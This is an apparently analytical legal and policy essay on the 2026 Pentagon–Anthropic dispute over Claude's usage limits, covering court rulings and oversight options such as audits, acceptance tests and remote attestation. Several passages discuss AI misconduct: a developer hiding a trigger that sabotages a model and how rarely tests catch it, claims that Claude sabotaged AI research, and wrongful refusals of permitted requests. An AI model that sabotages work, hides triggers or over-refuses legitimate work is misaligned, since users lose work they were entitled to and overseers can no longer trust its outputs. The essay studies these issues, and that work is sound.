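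The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president broad power to direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the Act allows several kinds of order, the most common of which requires a company to supply the government before its other customers. Such an order wouldn't have helped Hegseth, because he already had Claude and objected to its terms.

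The act also lets the president require a company to accept a contract. He can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that the government had barely used the allocation power since the 1950s. President Biden applied the act to AI, but only to make developers report information about their models. The Associated Press reported that some experts considered Hegseth's proposed use unprecedented.

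Hegseth could have ordered Anthropic to drop its two bans without changing Claude's weights or abilities. The government would argue that such an order changes only the terms of sale. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service, so the government is asking for a product the company doesn't sell. The regulations generally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't accept its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can override this.

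Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the act applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad wording on allocation arguably favoured the government. That concession deserves some weight because he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

The way Claude Gov worked also helps the government here, because the two bans were only promises and removing them wouldn't have changed any software. But that also means the order might have achieved less than Hegseth wanted, since the model would still have refused whatever it had been trained to refuse.

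To change that, the government would have had to order Anthropic to retrain Claude, which is much harder to justify because a retrained model looks more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the act lets them make a company accept contracts for things it doesn't normally produce. Baker replies that Congress would have needed to say so clearly, and it didn't. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under vague laws. The government's best answer is that the act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology, which could include retraining a model.

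An order to retrain might also violate the First Amendment. If a developer expresses its values in deciding how a model should behave, the government would be forcing it to express values it rejects. Courts haven't settled whether training a model counts as expression.

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, described the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety features, and as probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. That description fits retraining better than dropping a contract term, which Rozenshtein thought was the more likely target. Retraining would also have made the department depend on an unwilling company to build a model for use in war, when its own officials already feared that the company might secretly alter one.

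Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one was based on Anthropic being a security risk and the other on Claude being essential to security. The government could answer that a product can be essential even if its supplier is unreliable, as when a vaccine's only manufacturer keeps threatening to stop deliveries. But that would be a reason to secure the supply of Claude, and the government ended that supply by excluding Anthropic.

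Disobeying an order under the act can be a crime, so Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a court to suspend the order within days. As Baker notes, the government can sometimes get what it wants just by having such a power. But Amodei refused two days after the meeting, and Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently abandoned the act in favour of the designation and the ban. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that the act was due to expire in December 2026 and that the government had never tested it on the most advanced AI models.

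In the closest precedent, a federal magistrate in California ordered Apple in February 2016 to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. Apple fought the order, arguing that the government couldn't make it weaken its own product. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers but doesn't mention making companies produce anything. In a similar case in New York, a magistrate refused the government's request because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority.

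Hegseth would have had a stronger legal basis than the FBI, because the Defense Production Act was written to compel companies. He would also have been asking for more, since the FBI wanted help with particular phones, while a retrained Claude could have served the whole department for any lawful purpose. The FBI dropped the California case after someone else unlocked the phone, and the Department of War turned to other suppliers, so no appeals court decided whether the government could force a company to remove protections from its own product.

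## Whether the power to enforce is itself a risk

When the Department of War punished Anthropic, it argued that a supplier with usage restrictions has a veto over military operations. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power", and Emil Michael's memorandum claimed that Anthropic's terms would give it an "operational veto". If they are right, a developer becomes a more dangerous supplier as it gets better at enforcing its rules. Two federal courts reached opposite results in the dispute in 2026.

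### The veto argument

Here is the argument in four steps:

1. A supplier that can enforce a limit on its model can interrupt a military operation.
2. A military can't accept a supplier that can interrupt an operation.
3. A supplier that insists on a limit can enforce it.
4. A supplier that insists on limits is therefore an unacceptable risk.

The government tended to leave out the third step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

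A developer whose software blocks requests while the customer is working can interrupt an operation, even when the request is legitimate. Suppose a headquarters sends a model 2,000 permitted requests during an operation, and the model or its classifiers wrongly refuse 0.05% of them, a rate Anthropic has measured on ordinary traffic. The chance of at least one wrong refusal is about 63%. Rewording the request would usually fix the problem in a minute or two, but the operation might not allow that delay. This is the most convincing version of the government's worry, because it doesn't assume that anyone at the company means harm.

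But wrong refusals come from training and classifiers, not from contract terms. A developer that accepts an "all lawful purposes" clause can still deliver a model that refuses a lawful request. A contractual limit also doesn't, by itself, stop a model from answering. If the department had broken one of Anthropic's two bans, Claude Gov would have kept answering during the legal dispute unless its training made it refuse.

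The department's actions are hard to reconcile with the claim that a military can't accept a possible interruption. On the day Hegseth announced the designation, the department reached an agreement under which, by OpenAI's account, OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers for classified work. Hegseth also ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and the United States went to war with Iran the next day with Claude in its targeting software. The department could answer that a military may have to use a system it doesn't trust until it has a replacement. That explains why it kept using Claude, but not why it made the agreement with OpenAI.

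A military can also reduce the harm from an interruption by keeping a second model ready. If two models each wrongly refused 0.05% of requests, independently, both would wrongly refuse only one request in four million. Real models probably share many mistakes, because developers train them on similar examples, so the benefit would be smaller. Even a smaller benefit is a reason to buy from several suppliers rather than exclude one.

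People with military experience disagreed with the department too. The D.C. Circuit lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former defence secretary Leon Panetta and from a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Their view isn't decisive, because they are no longer responsible for how operations turn out. But it makes it harder to claim that no military could accept such limits.

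The weakest step is the claim that a supplier can enforce any limit it insists on. Anthropic insisted on two limits it had no technical means to enforce on Claude Gov, and the government's account of the danger changed as this became clear. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leadership would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were calling the threat "model poisoning" and telling the Northern District of California that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

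A developer does control what it trains into a model. In *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, Pearl (2026) reports that machine learning researchers complained that Claude was sabotaging their work. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when it serves them, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. The researchers could see that the model did badly at a task but couldn't tell whether the cause was a deliberate limit, excessive caution or inability. An officer using a new version of Claude Gov would have the same problem.

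Unlike those researchers, the department tests each version before using it, which protects it well against a broad restriction but poorly against a saboteur. If a new version refused 1% of the scenarios that matter to the department, a test of 300 random scenarios would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one refusal. If the developer had instead hidden a trigger that affected one scenario in 100,000, the same test would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

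The government offered no evidence that Anthropic had hidden a trigger or planned to, and any other supplier could also hide one. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining basis for its concern about Anthropic in particular was the department's distrust of the company.

### Judge Lin's rulings

Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It suspended the president's order to all agencies, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252, and put both sides back where they had been before 27 February. The injunction didn't require the department to use Claude or stop the department from changing suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 2 April but didn't ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later asked that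 court to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

In her final judgment of 27 August, made on the written record without a trial, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. But she rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as claims against some agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps.

The Northern District of California held that Anthropic wasn't a supply chain risk under the statute. Judge Lin read the law's reference to sabotage by an "adversary" as covering covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. She noted that many defence suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. In her view, a company doesn't become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or negotiating stubbornly.

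Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped two safeguards. The law required him to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work, but his letters didn't discuss any. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic and so was a poor choice to judge whether the company was a security threat. Michael explained that his office had taken over this work in a reorganisation, but nobody had changed the regulation.

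The First Amendment claim depended on why the government acted. Lin first asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the measures, and then whether the government had shown that it would have done the same without the statements. Michael had complained in a memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But the usage restrictions had been in place for two years, and in that time the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin concluded that the government was making an example of a critic.

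One of Lin's supporting points is less convincing. The government's lawyers had written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, and she took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the department's terms. But Hegseth's ultimatum threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused, which suggests that accepting would have prevented it.

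But the ultimatum creates a different problem for the government. A company willing to sabotage its own model could do so after signing any clause the department wanted, so Anthropic's signature would not have removed that danger. Either the danger was something other than sabotage, or Anthropic's refusal to sign doesn't explain the designation.

Lin also held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard the company's answer before acting. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin thought a chance to respond mattered because the department had misunderstood how the technology worked, a mistake Anthropic could easily have corrected. She relied partly on an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit itself faulted the government for labelling a firm called Hesai a "Chinese military company" without hearing from it first.

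By the end, the government no longer defended Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin cancelled the ban and the designation but again left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

In the Washington case, three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under section 4713. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department gets vital AI during a war. At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The department then reconsidered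 the designation and upheld it in early June, according to Miller (2026) in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Rao joined.

Section 4713 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that this described spies and saboteurs. The majority instead relied on ordinary definitions, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. To manipulate something is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control"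 it, and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition includes a bad motive, so the majority considered only what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it".

On this reading, training a model to refuse a task is enough, because the developer has skilfully arranged the product's design in a way that stops the customer from using it for that task. The majority noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". It also relied on Claude's past refusals and on Anthropic's control over new versions.

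Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas describing the danger as "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. That is a reasonable fear about refusals, even though Anthropic can't reach a deployed model. Control through new versions works more slowly. If the department disliked the next version, it could keep the current one while it looked for another supplier, as it did in 2026. That would be expensive, but different from a model failing in the middle of an operation.

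The majority's evidence also applies to much more than the two bans. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make nerve agents or biological weapons, which also means designing a product to deny a use, and every serious developer does something similar. The department must still find that an exclusion is necessary, but the majority thought courts owed it "more deference" on national security, so in practice the department's own judgement would be the main limit on its power.

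The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, in which Katsas points out that Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding and still won a $200 million agreement in 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only once Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas thought Hegseth's insults were a poor basis for judging an official decision, and found that, apart from its "flourishes", the post was about the contract.

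The majority also saw nothing unfair in the procedure, because the department told Anthropic of the exclusion promptly and then let it respond. Anthropic (2026) said in a brief to the court that it received the notice on 4 March but did not receive the formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March, after it had sued.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the statute didn't authorise the exclusion, so she didn't address the First Amendment question. Lawyers often interpret a general term at the end of a list by the specific terms before it. In the statute, "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. Henderson concluded from this and the law's history that Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic, by contrast, had published its limits and put them in a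 contract.

A defender of the majority could reply that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and that the word would be unnecessary if the whole list already required malice. This is a fair point about grammar, but it is weaker for "manipulate", which often suggests trickery in everyday English. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with Henderson about the history and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

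Henderson also warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department finds unreasonable. Anthropic was willing to enforce its two bans but could not do so, at least by technical means, so its case shows that a supplier can lose even without the ability she described.

Anthropic's 13 October request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. Morse predicts that the full court will agree to rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favor of the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee Anthropic a win.

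### Why two statutes gave two results

The two rulings differ in these ways:

| Question | Judge Lin, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What is the broadest conduct covered? | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law targets hostile, covert acts | No |
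| How could Anthropic affect the model? | Not after delivery, and the department tests each new version | Through training, including the training of later versions |
| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic needed a hearing first | Yes, Anthropic could respond afterwards |

The courts reached different results because the two statutes are worded differently. An American company is an unlikely "adversary", and "subvert" suggests betrayal, which "manipulate" may not. A judge could therefore agree with both courts' interpretations.

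The wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive, because the constitutional question was nearly the same in both cases. Each court reasoned that something Anthropic had done for years without being punished wasn't the cause. The D.C. Circuit majority ruled out its speech on this basis, and Lin ruled out its restrictions on Claude's use. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and a public criticism, so the timing of what followed can't show which of the two was the cause.

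The courts were also judging different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which a refused contract term could plausibly explain. Hegseth had threatened that exclusion two days before Amodei's statement and had tied it to the clause. Lin also reviewed an order to every federal agency and a ban on doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal of a military contract term is a poor reason to stop the Department of Veterans Affairs from using Claude, so retaliation explains those broader measures much better. The rulings are hardest to reconcile on the section 3252 designation, which Hegseth made on the same day as the exclusion the D.C. Circuit reviewed and for largely the same reasons.

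The burden of proof may matter here. In his memorandum, Michael blamed both the contract terms and Anthropic's behaviour in the press. Once Lin found that speech was a substantial reason, the government had to show that it would have acted anyway, and she held that it had failed to show this. The D.C. Circuit majority found no link between the speech and the exclusion, so it didn't need to ask what the department would have done if Anthropic had not spoken publicly.

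### Suppliers that run their own classifiers

The majority's reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to a supplier with real technical control. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers after the department has started using its models, whereas Anthropic couldn't affect a model already in use. A classifier that blocks a request denies a use, and a developer that changes the classifier controls how the product operates. If motive doesn't matter, it makes no difference that OpenAI would be enforcing red lines the department knew about.

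OpenAI would have some defences. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause, and the department agreed to its safety software, at least by OpenAI's account. The ruling also permits the department to exclude a supplier but doesn't require it to, so OpenAI is unaffected as long as the department is satisfied with it.

But agreement at the start didn't protect Anthropic for long. The department used Claude Gov under the two bans for almost a year and treated the bans as a security risk only after it changed its mind about the terms. If OpenAI's software blocked a lawful strike in 2027, the department could do the same to OpenAI. It would have to find that no milder remedy was reasonably available, but a court that followed the majority would probably accept that finding.

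Under Lin's reading of section 3252, or Henderson's of section 4713, a classifier that the department had openly agreed to wouldn't count as a threat unless the supplier used it deceptively. The majority's rule, by contrast, gives a developer designing a system for classified work a reason to keep its safeguards weak, or at least to let the department switch them off. Under that rule, giving up remote control, as Anthropic did, doesn't count in the developer's favor.

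A narrower contract rule could have met the department's main concern. It would require the developer to disclose every safeguard, give notice before changing one, and let a commander override a block and explain it afterwards. The developer would lose the power to stop a forbidden use, but it might learn of one if the contract also let it see the overrides. Neither side appears to have proposed this. Anthropic came closest when it suggested that the department call the company for exceptions.

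### Who should set the limits

The argument for leaving the decision to the government is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a programme's funding, but neither can dismiss Amodei. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". After the April order, according to Fox News, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche also insisted that operational control belongs to the president and the department.

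The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only brief supporting the department in the Washington case. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, makes a more careful version of the argument in a statement published by the institute. He agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" can't end judicial review, and accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

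The best reply is that setting conditions on a sale doesn't give a company command over the buyer. Anthropic could withhold consent for Claude to run an autonomous weapon, but it couldn't stop the department from building one. The department could buy from another supplier, and it did. Accountability is also weakest for the uses in dispute, since voters can't punish a president for a classified surveillance programme they have never heard of.

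Thayer's argument about dependence is stronger. The department needed about seven months to stop using Claude, and a term that a customer can easily refuse before signing is much harder to refuse once thousands of people rely on the product. That is a good reason to settle the terms early and keep a second supplier, but it doesn't justify treating a company as a saboteur when it has offered to help its customer leave.

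Amodei argued for the weapons ban mostly on grounds of reliability, which a developer is well placed to judge. Even small error rates matter at the scale of modern war. If a fully autonomous system had chosen the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran and misidentified one in 500, it would have hit two wrong targets. The people near those targets are not parties to the contract and can't protect themselves by choosing a better supplier.

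The department can answer that it knows more about war than Anthropic does. It tests its own weapons, and it may know that the alternative to using a model is worse, for example if human analysts misidentify one target in 200. A manufacturer that doubts its product can warn the customer and let the customer decide. This reply is strong when the department has tested the particular use and the manufacturer hasn't. It is weaker if the department skips its own tests, and a manufacturer that can't see the results can't tell whether the tests were done. A ban based on reliability should also end when the models become reliable enough, as Amodei seems to accept.

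The unreliability of AI models can't fully justify the ban on mass surveillance, because a model that did the job perfectly would be more dangerous to the people under surveillance. For this ban, Anthropic pointed to a gap in the law, telling the department that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". When Congress left commercially available records largely unprotected, an agency would have needed thousands of analysts to turn them into profiles of the whole population. AI models remove that practical limit without a vote in Congress.

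One objection is that Congress can close the gap in the law, and a company that closes it instead is making a political choice for everyone. People who like Anthropic's choice might feel differently about a supplier that refused to let the government enforce tax or environmental law. This comparison has some force, but a single company's refusal binds only its own customers. Congress can also overrule the company by passing a law that openly authorises the surveillance, so that the public can see what is being allowed. Until then, the company is declining to help with something that legislators never clearly considered.

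Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks companies and their contracts shouldn't settle duties that belong to states. A state's duty to distinguish civilians from fighters doesn't depend on a vendor's usage policy, and the state can't pass that duty on to the vendor. Private rules are also unstable. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic all loosened theirs within about two years, and the people the rules protected had no say. If the department had tracked an American in breach of Anthropic's terms, that person would probably have had no right to sue under the contract, because they weren't a party to it.

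The difficulty with this position is that if companies dropped their limits before Congress acted, the department would be constrained mainly by its own policies. A company's ban can fill that gap temporarily, and the dispute over Anthropic's two bans made many people aware that the gap existed.

Khlaaf's view is still stronger when the state itself wants the forbidden use. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the government can exclude a supplier for insisting on a limit, so private limits last only as long as the government tolerates them or the company can withstand being excluded. A statute would bind the department whichever supplier it chose, and no company would have to risk its business to defend it. But officials could secretly break a statute on a classified network too, unless someone independent of them had the right to check.

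## Ways to check a limit without relying on either party

Neither the Department of War nor its suppliers are well placed to check a limit on a classified network. The department can see how its staff use a model but may want to hide a violation, and a supplier that can see and stop every use has the veto Hegseth objected to. A third party with access to the records could find a violation without being able to interrupt an operation. The table compares this arrangement with five others.

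| Arrangement | Who sees how people use the model | Who can stop a use | Who can override the check | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records open to an inspector general or cleared auditor | The customer and the inspector | The customer, after a critical report | The secretary, by blocking an audit; the president, by dismissing the inspector | Audits of FBI wiretap applications |
| Supplier staff with clearances | The customer, and the staff it lets in | The customer; the supplier too, if it runs the software | The customer, by withdrawing access | OpenAI's agreement with the department |
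| Independent acceptance tests | Nobody new, because testers see only the model | Officials, by rejecting a version before use | Officials who accept a version despite bad results | The Pentagon's weapons testing office |
| Agreed notice and transition | Nobody new | Either side, once the notice period ends | Both sides, by agreeing to change the terms | Continuity clauses in federal contracts |
| Proof of the running model | Nobody new, because the proof covers only the software | Software that won't start without valid proof | Whoever controls the machines | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
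| Limits in statute | Congress, through reports | Congress and the courts | Officials with a power to waive the limit | The defence act for 2026 |

### Records that an inspector can read

The department could keep every prompt, answer and risk score on its own network and let an independent auditor read them there. This might be the department's inspector general, an official who audits it from within, or a private auditor with a security clearance. The auditor would read the records after the event, so the audit couldn't make an operation fail. The supplier would receive only the conclusion, such as "no breach found" or "one breach of the surveillance term, now corrected".

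The Justice Department's inspector general has done similar work on the FBI's applications for secret wiretaps. In March 2020, the office reported on 29 applications. The FBI couldn't find the supporting file for four of them, and the auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all the other 25. The FBI's own reviews had not fixed the problem, so this is good evidence that an outsider with a security clearance can find what an agency misses. Auditing a model would be harder, because the wiretap auditors had a list of factual claims to check, which an AI log doesn't provide.

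The main objection is that audits leak secrets. A complete record of what a military asked its models would reveal its plans and what it didn't know, so foreign spies would badly want it. The department can reduce this risk by making auditors read the log in place and take no copies. Auditors also add little risk when many people already have access. If 2,000 people can use a system and everyone is equally likely to leak, adding ten auditors raises the risk by 0.5%. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, responsible for two of the best-known recent leaks, had access through technical jobs, not audits. The objection is stronger against a private auditor who also works for the supplier's rivals.

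### A worked example with risk scores

Claude Gov already records risk scores that Anthropic can't read. Imagine a similar network that handles a million prompts a month and logs each prompt's risk score, from 0 to 100, and the office that sent it. In a typical office, one prompt in 1,000 scores above 90. One office sends 20,000 prompts, and 400 of them score above 90, when about 20 would be normal.

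Without an inspector, the supplier learns nothing. The network's administrators might notice, but they may answer to the same commanders as the office. The office could also have an innocent reason, such as working on defences against chemical weapons.

An inspector could read a random 50 of the 400 prompts. If a tenth of the 400 are forbidden, the sample has a 99.6% chance of including at least one. If only one in 100 is forbidden, the chance falls to about 42%. A high score alone proves little when forbidden requests are rare, but the inspector can read a high-scoring prompt and ask the office what legal authority it had.

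This could be enough to deter a breach. In the earlier invented example, the customer had a reason to comply once the chance of discovery passed 25%. If the inspector visits a third of all offices each year, finds the forbidden prompt in nearly every office that uses one, and proves and reports the breach 80% of the time, the overall chance is about 27%. The penalty may also be larger, since a critical report can end an official's career, whereas a supplier can only withdraw its product.

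An inspector who reads only high-scoring prompts would miss any that were wrongly given low scores. An office that profiles Americans, for example, might send thousands of requests to summarise someone's records, each with a score of 2. The sample therefore has to include low-scoring prompts too. If a quarter of an office's prompts are profiles, 20 chosen at random from that office will almost certainly include one. But if only 100 of the network's million prompts are profiles, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all of them about 90% of the time.

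An office could also split the work between several systems, with one model summarising the records, another ranking the people, and an ordinary database combining the results. Each system's log would contain only a part of the work that looked harmless. The inspector would need access to all the logs, and a case number that stayed attached to the material as it moved between systems.

The biggest weakness may be that the inspector can be blocked or dismissed. The Secretary of Defense can legally stop the department's inspector general from auditing sensitive operations or intelligence, although the inspector general must then tell Congress. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate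 anyone. If fear of dismissal suppressed half the critical reports in the invented example, the chance of discovery would fall to 13% and the breach would again be worth the risk. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, is safer because the president alone can't dismiss its head, but it has often struggled to get access to intelligence programmes.

### Supplier staff as witnesses

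OpenAI says its cleared staff provide "additional assurance" that the department won't use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. These staff understand the models much better than most inspectors would, and might recognise a suspicious pattern that a lawyer would miss. But OpenAI also says its safety researchers will help improve the systems over time, so checking on the customer may be a small part of their job.

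They depend on both sides. Their employer wants to keep the contract, and the department decides which rooms and systems they can access. If the department withdraws a clearance, they can do little about it, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that such decisions deserve great deference.

Secrecy rules can keep a cleared engineer from telling the company about a breach, but the engineer could tell an inspector general who is allowed to hear it. MeriTalk describes a June 2026 bill that would protect personnel who report AI misuse and create confidential and anonymous channels for them. Anonymity may offer little protection when only a few people could have made the complaint, such as when a supplier has five engineers on a classified project.

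### Testing each version before it goes into use

The department and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude Gov. An office that doesn't use the model could run these tests instead and give both sides the results. The supplier would first disclose every limit it had trained into the model. One set of prompts would cover permitted tasks, so the department would discover unwanted refusals before an operation. A second set would cover prohibited tasks, so the supplier would know whether its safeguards still worked on the customer's machines. If a version failed, the old one would stay in use.

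The Pentagon has a suitable office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which is separate from the programmes that buy weapons. A Senate committee's draft defence act would require it to make sure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Arms Control Today notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

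In the defence act for 2026, Congress has already required a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The act requires assessments only of systems with at least 500 users a year, and it excludes those used purely for research. A targeting model with 40 specialist users might therefore go unassessed, even though its mistakes could be far worse than an office chatbot's.

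Even a perfect test can't show how people use the model after they accept it. Testing helps most with the department's fear of hidden restrictions and least with Anthropic's fear that the model will be used for surveillance.

### Notice before either side leaves

A contract could plan for a changeover like the one from Claude by requiring either side to give, say, 180 days' notice. During that time, the supplier would keep the current version running but could withhold new ones. The customer would suspend the disputed use, and an arbitrator with a security clearance would decide whether the contract allowed that use.

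Federal contracts have long included similar terms. One standard clause in service contracts lets the government require a departing contractor to help its successor for up to 90 days after the contract expires. Another requires a contractor to keep working while a claim is being disputed. But OpenAI's 2025 agreement was a prototype deal. Such deals are exempt from most standard purchasing rules, so the parties would have to write these protections in themselves. Ninety days would also have been too short for the department, which needed about seven months to replace Claude.

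A supplier that must give an agreed period of notice can't leave suddenly, so it loses most of its power to disrupt an operation. But a forbidden use might continue for months, because only the customer can suspend that use on its own network. Notice also doesn't help anyone discover a breach, so it would work best together with an inspector.

### Proof of which model is running

A customer with its own copy of a model could replace it or switch off its classifiers. Remote attestation can detect this without revealing any prompts. When the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of the model and its safeguards, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The person checking the machine sends it a random number, and a chip signs that number and the fingerprint with a secret key from the chip's manufacturer. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The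 person then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones.

This could assure Anthropic that the department was running the agreed safeguards, and assure the department that nobody had secretly changed the model, which was Michael's original fear. But the fingerprint wouldn't reveal a hidden trigger already in the approved version.

Apple has used the technique since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too large for a phone. An iPhone sends a request only to a server that proves it is running software Apple has published for inspection. Such proof matters because reviewing source code may not establish which software is actually running. A British centre examined source code from the Chinese company Huawei, but its oversight board reported in 2018 that the centre's staff, who had British security clearances, couldn't confirm that the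 code they reviewed matched the software in the country's telephone networks.

The same method can protect the log. If the department sent the inspector a fingerprint of each day's records, the inspector could later detect any change to them but couldn't learn their contents from the fingerprint alone. Attestation could also prove that the logging software was switched on.

Attestation is vulnerable to someone with physical access to the server, and a military has complete access to its own servers. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used that access and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys and forge proofs. A forged proof would be much harder to explain away than a disagreement about a contract's wording, but the department could also run a different model on another machine. There is no well-known case of a military using attestation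 to show that it had obeyed a supplier's usage policy. The Senate committee's draft has a section titled "Artificial intelligence functional bill of materials", according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). A bill of materials is normally a list of a product's components, which a buyer would need before it could check them.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) in March, soon after the department excluded Anthropic. It would stop the department from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, and from monitoring or profiling people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". The surveillance ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data", so it covers records an agency has bought. Unlike the language OpenAI agreed to in March, the ban doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

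Slotkin's limit on autonomous weapons is looser. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", close to the flexible standard in Directive 3000.09. But it refers to the directive by its 2023 date, so the department couldn't loosen the law by rewriting the directive. The secretary could waive this limit for up to a year at a time, but would have to notify Congress within five days and certify that the weapon is no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result the commander didn't intend.

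That test is demanding because, if human operators make an error once in 200 attempts, testers would need about 600 realistic trials without an error to be 95% confident that the weapon is at least as good. The secretary can't waive the bill's nuclear and surveillance bans, but the bill provides for no audits, penalties or right to sue.

Several other senators introduced bills in June. Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), covers weapon systems in which AI only recommends or prioritises targets, a use that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms forbid. LegiScan's *US SB4697* (2026) lists the bill as in committee with one sponsor. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, which also had only one sponsor, would restrict domestic surveillance and most fully autonomous weapons. She planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence act (Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate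 military uses of AI* (2026)).

Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would let operators "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" a weapon's use of force, but it guarantees human responsibility only "when appropriate given system design". A department that designed a weapon to work without a radio link might argue that nobody needed to be able to stop it.

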